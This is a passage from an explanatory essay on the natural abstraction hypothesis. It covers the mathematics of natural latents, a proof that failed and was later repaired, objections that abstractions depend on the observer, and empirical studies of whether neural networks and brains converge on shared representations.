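Some readers doubted that this was a defect, arguing that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds and that a short report of one decisive experiment can properly overturn a scientist's concepts. That is a fair defence of this example, but 50 bits is a small difference. Two language models whose predictions differ by a tenth of a bit per word are 50 bits apart after 500 words. Their concepts may well match in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix in July 2024. If both agents construct their latents by a particular resampling method, the latents can diverge only up to a limit, but that limit grows with the number of observables, and they called it "mediocre". The 2025 paper still assumes exact agreement.

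Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables, so the earlier dispute about the choice of variables applies here too. The choice matters even for ordinary concepts. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, so if the observables are atoms, "dog" is not redundant and therefore not a natural latent.

"Dog" would have met the 2023 definition on this point. That definition required only that you could still work out the latent after dropping any one observable, and you can still tell that a dog is a dog if one atom is missing. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* later introduced the requirement that each observable be enough on its own. Meeting it takes larger observables, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest using several random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs each. You can learn nearly the same general facts about dogs from each set, and the sets are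 nearly independent given those facts.

That seems a good account of dogs in general, though it applies only once someone has sorted the dogs from the cats. (Wentworth says natural latents can help find such clusters too.) It accounts less well for a particular dog. One commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* complained that the theory lumps together particular objects and kinds of object, which introductory linguistics courses teach students to distinguish.

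Finally, Bob's latent must account for everything the two observables have in common. This is easy to satisfy if his whole detailed picture of the gas counts as the latent, but then the theorem implies only that the temperature is some function of the trillions of numbers in Bob's head. It doesn't provide a way to find that function or establish whether anyone could compute it in a reasonable time, so the encrypted file that troubled the 2023 critics would still meet the condition.

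None of this shows that minds use natural latents, and the paper argues only informally that they do. The argument is that a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should track whatever is redundant across many. Both points are plausible, and the paper adds that neural networks already seem to share many internal representations. But the claim that minds converge on natural latents remains a conjecture.

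### A proof that failed and was replaced

The redundancy condition in the 2025 paper is stricter than the one Wentworth and Lorell started with. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and you get goosebumps below the same temperature. The temperature mediates between the mirror and your skin. Checking either one gives you as much information about the temperature as checking both, but not the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a *stochastic* natural latent, because the observables give the same information about it without determining it. "Cold enough for fog" is a *deterministic* natural latent, because you can determine it from either the mirror or your skin.

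The stochastic version covers cases like the bias of a coin, which no number of flips can determine exactly. It fits even this case only roughly, because a second, equally long batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. Doubling the data narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. The stochastic version also lets a latent carry any amount of irrelevant noise, which weakens the guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that it had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in an earlier draft of their paper. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* had introduced the stricter version in July 2024. That version gave cleaner results, but the worry was that it might apply to far fewer systems.

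Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and four months later they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They claimed that the error would grow by a factor of at most about nine.

The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, if a latent is redundant over X₁ and X₂, and you replace its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone, the new latent will be nearly as redundant as the old. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the lemma's proof was wrong while trying to improve the bound. One step scaled all the errors down towards zero and then treated the KL divergence as an ordinary squared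 distance. That approximation requires the ratio between the two probabilities to be close to one, and scaling the errors down doesn't bring it closer. They had a counterexample to the bound, and further work produced cases in which the error grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell soon put the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80%.

The damage was smaller than that. The theorems in the September paper use the strict definition of redundancy from the start, so they never depended on the lemma. By the end of October, Lorell had proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well you can tell from a single sample which of two distributions it came from, and under this measure the errors grow by at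 most a factor of five. Lorell was unsure whether it was the right measure. The KL divergence has a direct meaning for a mind that makes predictions, since it is the number of extra bits the mind needs when it uses the wrong model.

The original conjecture stayed open for most of another year. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, reported long computer searches in which the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. They nearly proved the special case of two evenly balanced binary observables, and guessed that an automated prover might settle the rest within a year or two.

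In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a general proof for two observables, checked by computer in the proof language Lean. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other researchers have since reduced the constant to 96, shown that it can't be below 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

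The conjecture is now a theorem, though not yet a very practical one. The constant in the bound is 96, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of about 0.1 bits, but a stochastic latent with an error of 0.1 bits guarantees almost nothing useful. The proof also doesn't provide a method for finding the deterministic latent, and Lorell did not try to write the proof out in prose.

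### What is still missing

A natural latent is a single summary of a chosen set of observables, whereas a mind has a whole system of concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski introduced to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), starts from the system. *Research Directions in Condensation* describes it as a theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. It offers a way to compare whole models, each with many latents, by how well they organise information. Its "objectivity theorem" gives conditions under which two agents' models must contain matching latents, a role similar to that of the translation theorem. The two theories have much the same aim, and researchers have only recently begun to work out how they are related mathematically.

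In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents the first core mathematical piece of a future theory, lists what is still missing, and says that he and Lorell now work mainly on finding the next piece. With natural latents, you can show that the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas matter, but not how a mind should represent them, what law relates them, or how to discover such laws in general from the behaviour of the molecules. Another gap is getting from the summary back to the details. Nobody has a general and efficient method for generating a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one small region from the temperature, because the region has to fit its surroundings, and those need a realistic arrangement too.

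Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to charts of software dependencies, consist of boxes joined by wires. If that format is natural for all high-level descriptions, he would like a proof. One commenter suggested that people can follow only a few interacting causes at a time, so they draw diagrams of things that have only a few. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If so, the format reflects human limits at least as much as the world.

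The plan describes two routes. The "territory-first" route, which produced natural latents, studies physical systems to find out which summaries suit them, regardless of who is summarising. The "mind-first" route starts from trained neural networks. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world, look for internal structures that recur across them, and use those to infer the structure of the world. Wentworth thinks this will probably need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. A commenter objected that the basic form of that theory describes an ideal learner that considers every setting, while real training moves only from one setting to nearby ones. Wentworth says the mind-first route is less well understood, and he and Lorell were working on it by the end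 of 2025.

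## Whether different minds and networks converge in fact

The translation theorem establishes when one mind's concept must be a function of another's, but not whether real minds use such concepts. The argument that they do is informal. Minds are too small to track everything, so they have to discard most information. Most minds need to predict similar things, and only a few short summaries work well for those predictions, so minds will tend to end up with the same summaries.

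When a bus pulls away from its stop, a cyclist, a late passenger and a pigeon in the road all need to know where it is heading and how fast, even though they have very different brains and aims. None of them needs to know about the threads in the seat covers.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since even a small gear has some ten trillion atoms for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. The evidence for the third is the success of science, subject to the doubts already described about how few "few" is. Most of the dispute is about the second, because what a mind needs to predict seems to depend on what it wants and can sense.

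### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood rejected the second premise in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argued that minds that share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike.

Harwood's main example is a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips the colour of the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B wants a white rim and a black four-by-four square in the middle. Both see the whole board and must use a short program. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to develop "rim" and "middle", with each player's concepts useless to the other. A player with plenty of memory needs none of these concepts, since it can store a separate instruction for every pixel.

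The concepts a system forms also depend on its senses. A robot with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept "blue". Harwood concluded that convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. He warned that with so many conditions, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

Wentworth fully accepted only one of the four conditions, a similar environment. He said that senses can differ, although minds with very different senses need more ability before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Goals and constraints can also differ, as long as they reward general-purpose ability, which the pixel game does not, and the system acquires that ability.

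Another commenter put both players on the same board. A now has to predict B's moves, so A needs the concept of a rim after all. This is a neat reply, but it makes B part of A's environment, and the rim matters to A only because B cares about it.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) asked Wentworth why pressure should be a natural abstraction for someone who cares only about where one particular molecule of a gas will be, since knowing the pressure doesn't help to locate it. Wentworth replied that, because of chaos, no feasible measurement of the gas now would predict the molecule's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature do. Someone who wants to know the tenth digit of its position can't predict that digit at all, so no summary would help them.

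This reply assumes a certain precision of measurement, and Wentworth agreed that an observer with different senses could have different summaries. Strictly speaking, then, natural abstractions depend on the observer. His case for convergence rests on what capable agents do about their limits. He compared them to players of a game who learn only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building tools that would help under many possible rules. An agent with goals like this benefits from learning many abstractions and picking up new ones when it needs them, as people who can't see heat do by building thermal cameras.

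Soto found this argument reasonable but wanted a quantitative one. That seems right, because differences in goals and senses affect which concepts a mind starts with, and the argument includes no estimate of how much of that effect remains once the mind becomes very capable.

### What would count against it

A claim about "most" cognitive systems is hard to refute with counterexamples. Harwood imagines a tarantula that attends lectures on Bulgarian history and still has no concept of Bulgaria. Nobody would count this case against the hypothesis, but a defender could dismiss more serious ones in the same way.

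Wentworth told Harwood that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find generally capable systems in the same environment that failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. It would also count against the hypothesis if weaker systems used a continuous range of blended concepts instead of drawing on a discrete set.

There is a risk of circularity because Wentworth also says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If researchers judged generality by that standard, they would exclude any system that failed to converge as not general enough. To avoid this, they would have to measure ability some other way, such as by performance on a wide range of tasks, before comparing concepts.

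### Wentworth's own experiments

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed three kinds of experiment as steps towards the "thermometer" for abstractions. Wentworth would simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether only a little information about each part mattered far away. He would then check whether people recognised that information as their own concepts. Finally, he would train predictors in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the predictors.

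He made the most progress with the first kind. For *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), he generated a network of 50,000 variables on a plane, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. He picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 variables, and asked how many numbers it takes to summarise everything in one patch that helps to predict the other. In a linear system with this kind of noise, the answer is the rank of the matrix of covariances between the patches, which a computer can easily find.

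The answer was at most seven, and probably three once he discounted values small enough to be rounding errors. For a third patch it was at most eight, and again probably three. The two most important numbers were almost the same in both cases, with correlations of about 0.996. When he enlarged a patch, its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the summary wasn't just a list of the variables on the boundary.

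The results depended on the network's layout. In a random network where any variable is only a few steps from any other, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and those for different patches matched only some of the time. Wentworth considers such networks a poor model of physical space, where most things are far apart.

This is good evidence that one simple kind of world abstracts well. But the experiment involves no learning, so it provides no evidence about whether different minds converge. Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating small regions as linear, but that approach failed because of chaos.

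Wentworth's tests in 2022 were smaller. According to *the plan 2022 update*, he tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, which "worked quite well". He and Jeffery Andrade also tried to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that switch on and off, which "basically did not work". Wentworth later described that summer's experiments as relatively simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The experiments tested the idea of information at a distance, not his later definitions. He said he ran experiments to guide his own thinking, not to produce proof that would stand up to critics. That is sensible for early research, but it gives other people little evidence for judging the hypothesis.

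Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating a grant application from Wentworth, recalled in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that Wentworth proposed possibly releasing products to test his hypotheses. Wentworth and Lorell do not seem to have published a larger test of convergence since, and the 2025 update of *The Plan* reports none. The evidence on convergence therefore comes almost entirely from other researchers, most of whom were not testing Wentworth's theory.

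### Children learning words

Wentworth often points out that toddlers learn words from very few examples. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed preschool children one or more objects with a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. Children who had seen one Dalmatian often extended the word to other dogs, while those who had seen three mostly kept it for Dalmatians. This makes sense if the children already had a few candidate categories in mind and thought it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples of a word meaning "dog" to be Dalmatians.

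That supports the idea that concepts come before words, at least in humans. But it is weak evidence about minds in general, because children have much the same brains as the adults whose words they are learning.

A network trained on a child's experience can learn some of the same words as the child. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, trained a network from scratch on 61 hours of video from a camera on a child's head and the speech the child heard. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The test covered only 22 concepts, but the network did this without a human brain or the millions of captioned photographs that most such systems learn from.

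### Networks compared with one another

The best-known claim of convergence between networks comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks are by giving both the same items. Each network turns an item into a long list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in both spaces and recorded the fraction that the two lists shared. The similarity score is the average of these fractions. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better across a range of tasks were also more like each other. The researchers then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The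 better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangements of the pictures.

The trend is striking, but the highest score across text and images was only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for roughly a thousand items. At that score, a caption and its picture share, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, which is far from agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

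Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage of text. They trained a program to translate between two models' embeddings without showing it any passage's embeddings from both models. For the best pair of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. In some cases the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

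Translation was feasible here even without a dictionary, which is relevant to the worry that two minds might hold the same information in forms nobody could feasibly translate. However, all the training passages came from the same collection, and the models had learned from broadly similar text.

A more recent analysis weakens the general claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can inflate the usual similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the items repeatedly to see what score each pair of networks would get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces disappeared, but agreement about which items are near each other survived, even between images and text. For example, two networks may both place wolves near dogs but differ in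 how far they place both from teapots. Translation between text-embedding models may have worked so well because those models are more alike than a vision model and a language model are.

### Networks compared with brains

Brains are a useful comparison because they were not trained with the methods used for networks. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared many vision networks with one another and with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on the match.

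That is close to the hypothesis's prediction that very different systems share a short summary. But brain scans are coarse, since each point in a scan averages over many neurons, so this method could easily miss differences between the finer concepts of brains and networks.

*A Large-Scale Examination of Inductive Biases Shaping High-Level Visual Representation in Brains and Machines* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models to find what makes a network resemble the brain, changing one factor at a time where possible. Networks of quite different designs, trained for different tasks, predicted brain activity about equally well. The choice of training images made the largest difference. These results support the view that architecture matters little, but they also suggest that much of the convergence comes from shared data.

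### Where networks differ

Systems can score almost the same on a standard test and still have learned different things. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the cook thanked the nurse" doesn't imply "the nurse thanked the cook".

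In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked inside much smaller networks. They trained these to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as working out which single rotation has the same effect as two rotations in a row. The networks all seemed to use the same general kind of algorithm. But that algorithm can be built from various components, and training runs differed in which components the network learned and in what order.

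This finding counts against the idea that every network learns the same things, and people often cite it as evidence against convergence. But the components came from a fixed list determined by the mathematics of each group. Wentworth predicts roughly this pattern for narrow systems, with different systems using different parts of a discrete set.

Later work on a related task found more similarity between networks. Earlier researchers had described several distinct ways that networks do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that these are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they found in networks of two different designs. Whether two networks do the same thing therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe them.

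A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of separate features, which researchers hope correspond to the network's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same part of the same language model, changing only the random starting point. With about 131,000 features in each, only 30% were shared. Since the underlying model was the same, the differences came from the autoencoders. Their features are therefore not yet a reliable list of a model's concepts, which makes it hard to compare the concepts of two different models.

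### Why similar representations may not be natural abstractions

A high similarity score doesn't show which concepts a network uses. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed and temperature as two separate numbers, suitably scaled, and another stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This change rotates or reflects the space, so all distances stay the same and the two networks get a perfect score on measures that compare nearest neighbours. But the second network uses the kind of blended concepts that the hypothesis says minds avoid.

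Networks may also converge because their training data is similar. They mostly learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so two networks that represent dogs similarly may have learned human categories rather than ones that exist independently of people. More varied data doesn't entirely remove this problem, because even satellite images and protein structures come from instruments that people designed, recording at scales that people found interesting. Networks do converge on edge detectors for images, but these are close to the best possible way to encode a small patch of almost any picture, so this convergence gives little reason to expect agreement about more complicated concepts.

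Nearly all of these networks share a training method too, gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that produce the same picture. Some evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked, and gradient descent produced the others. Although the outputs were almost identical, changing a single connection in the evolved networks could alter one meaningful part of the picture, while the trained networks were disorganized inside. The result may not carry over to large models, because these networks were tiny and each drew a single image. Still, it shows that the training method can greatly affect a network's internal structure even when the task is the same.

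The best reply to the objection about shared data comes from chemistry, where people choose which substances to include in a dataset, but the forces between atoms don't depend on human tastes or categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of letters, others as a graph or as the positions of its atoms. Models trained on different datasets had very similar representations of small molecules. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the more accurate ones had more similar representations.

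When Edamadaka and colleagues tested structures very unlike the training data, however, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. This result is compatible with Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, which requires systems to interact with mostly the same environment. It also means that the convergence seen so far does not show what models will do with things none of them has encountered.

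None of these studies tests mediation or redundancy, the two conditions that define a natural latent. Two networks could represent a feature in exactly the same way even if it met neither condition. To test the conditions, researchers would have to start from a particular feature inside a network, such as one that responds to the colour of a bicycle. They would then check whether each patch of the frame is enough to determine the feature's value (redundancy), and whether the patches share any other information once that value is known (mediation).
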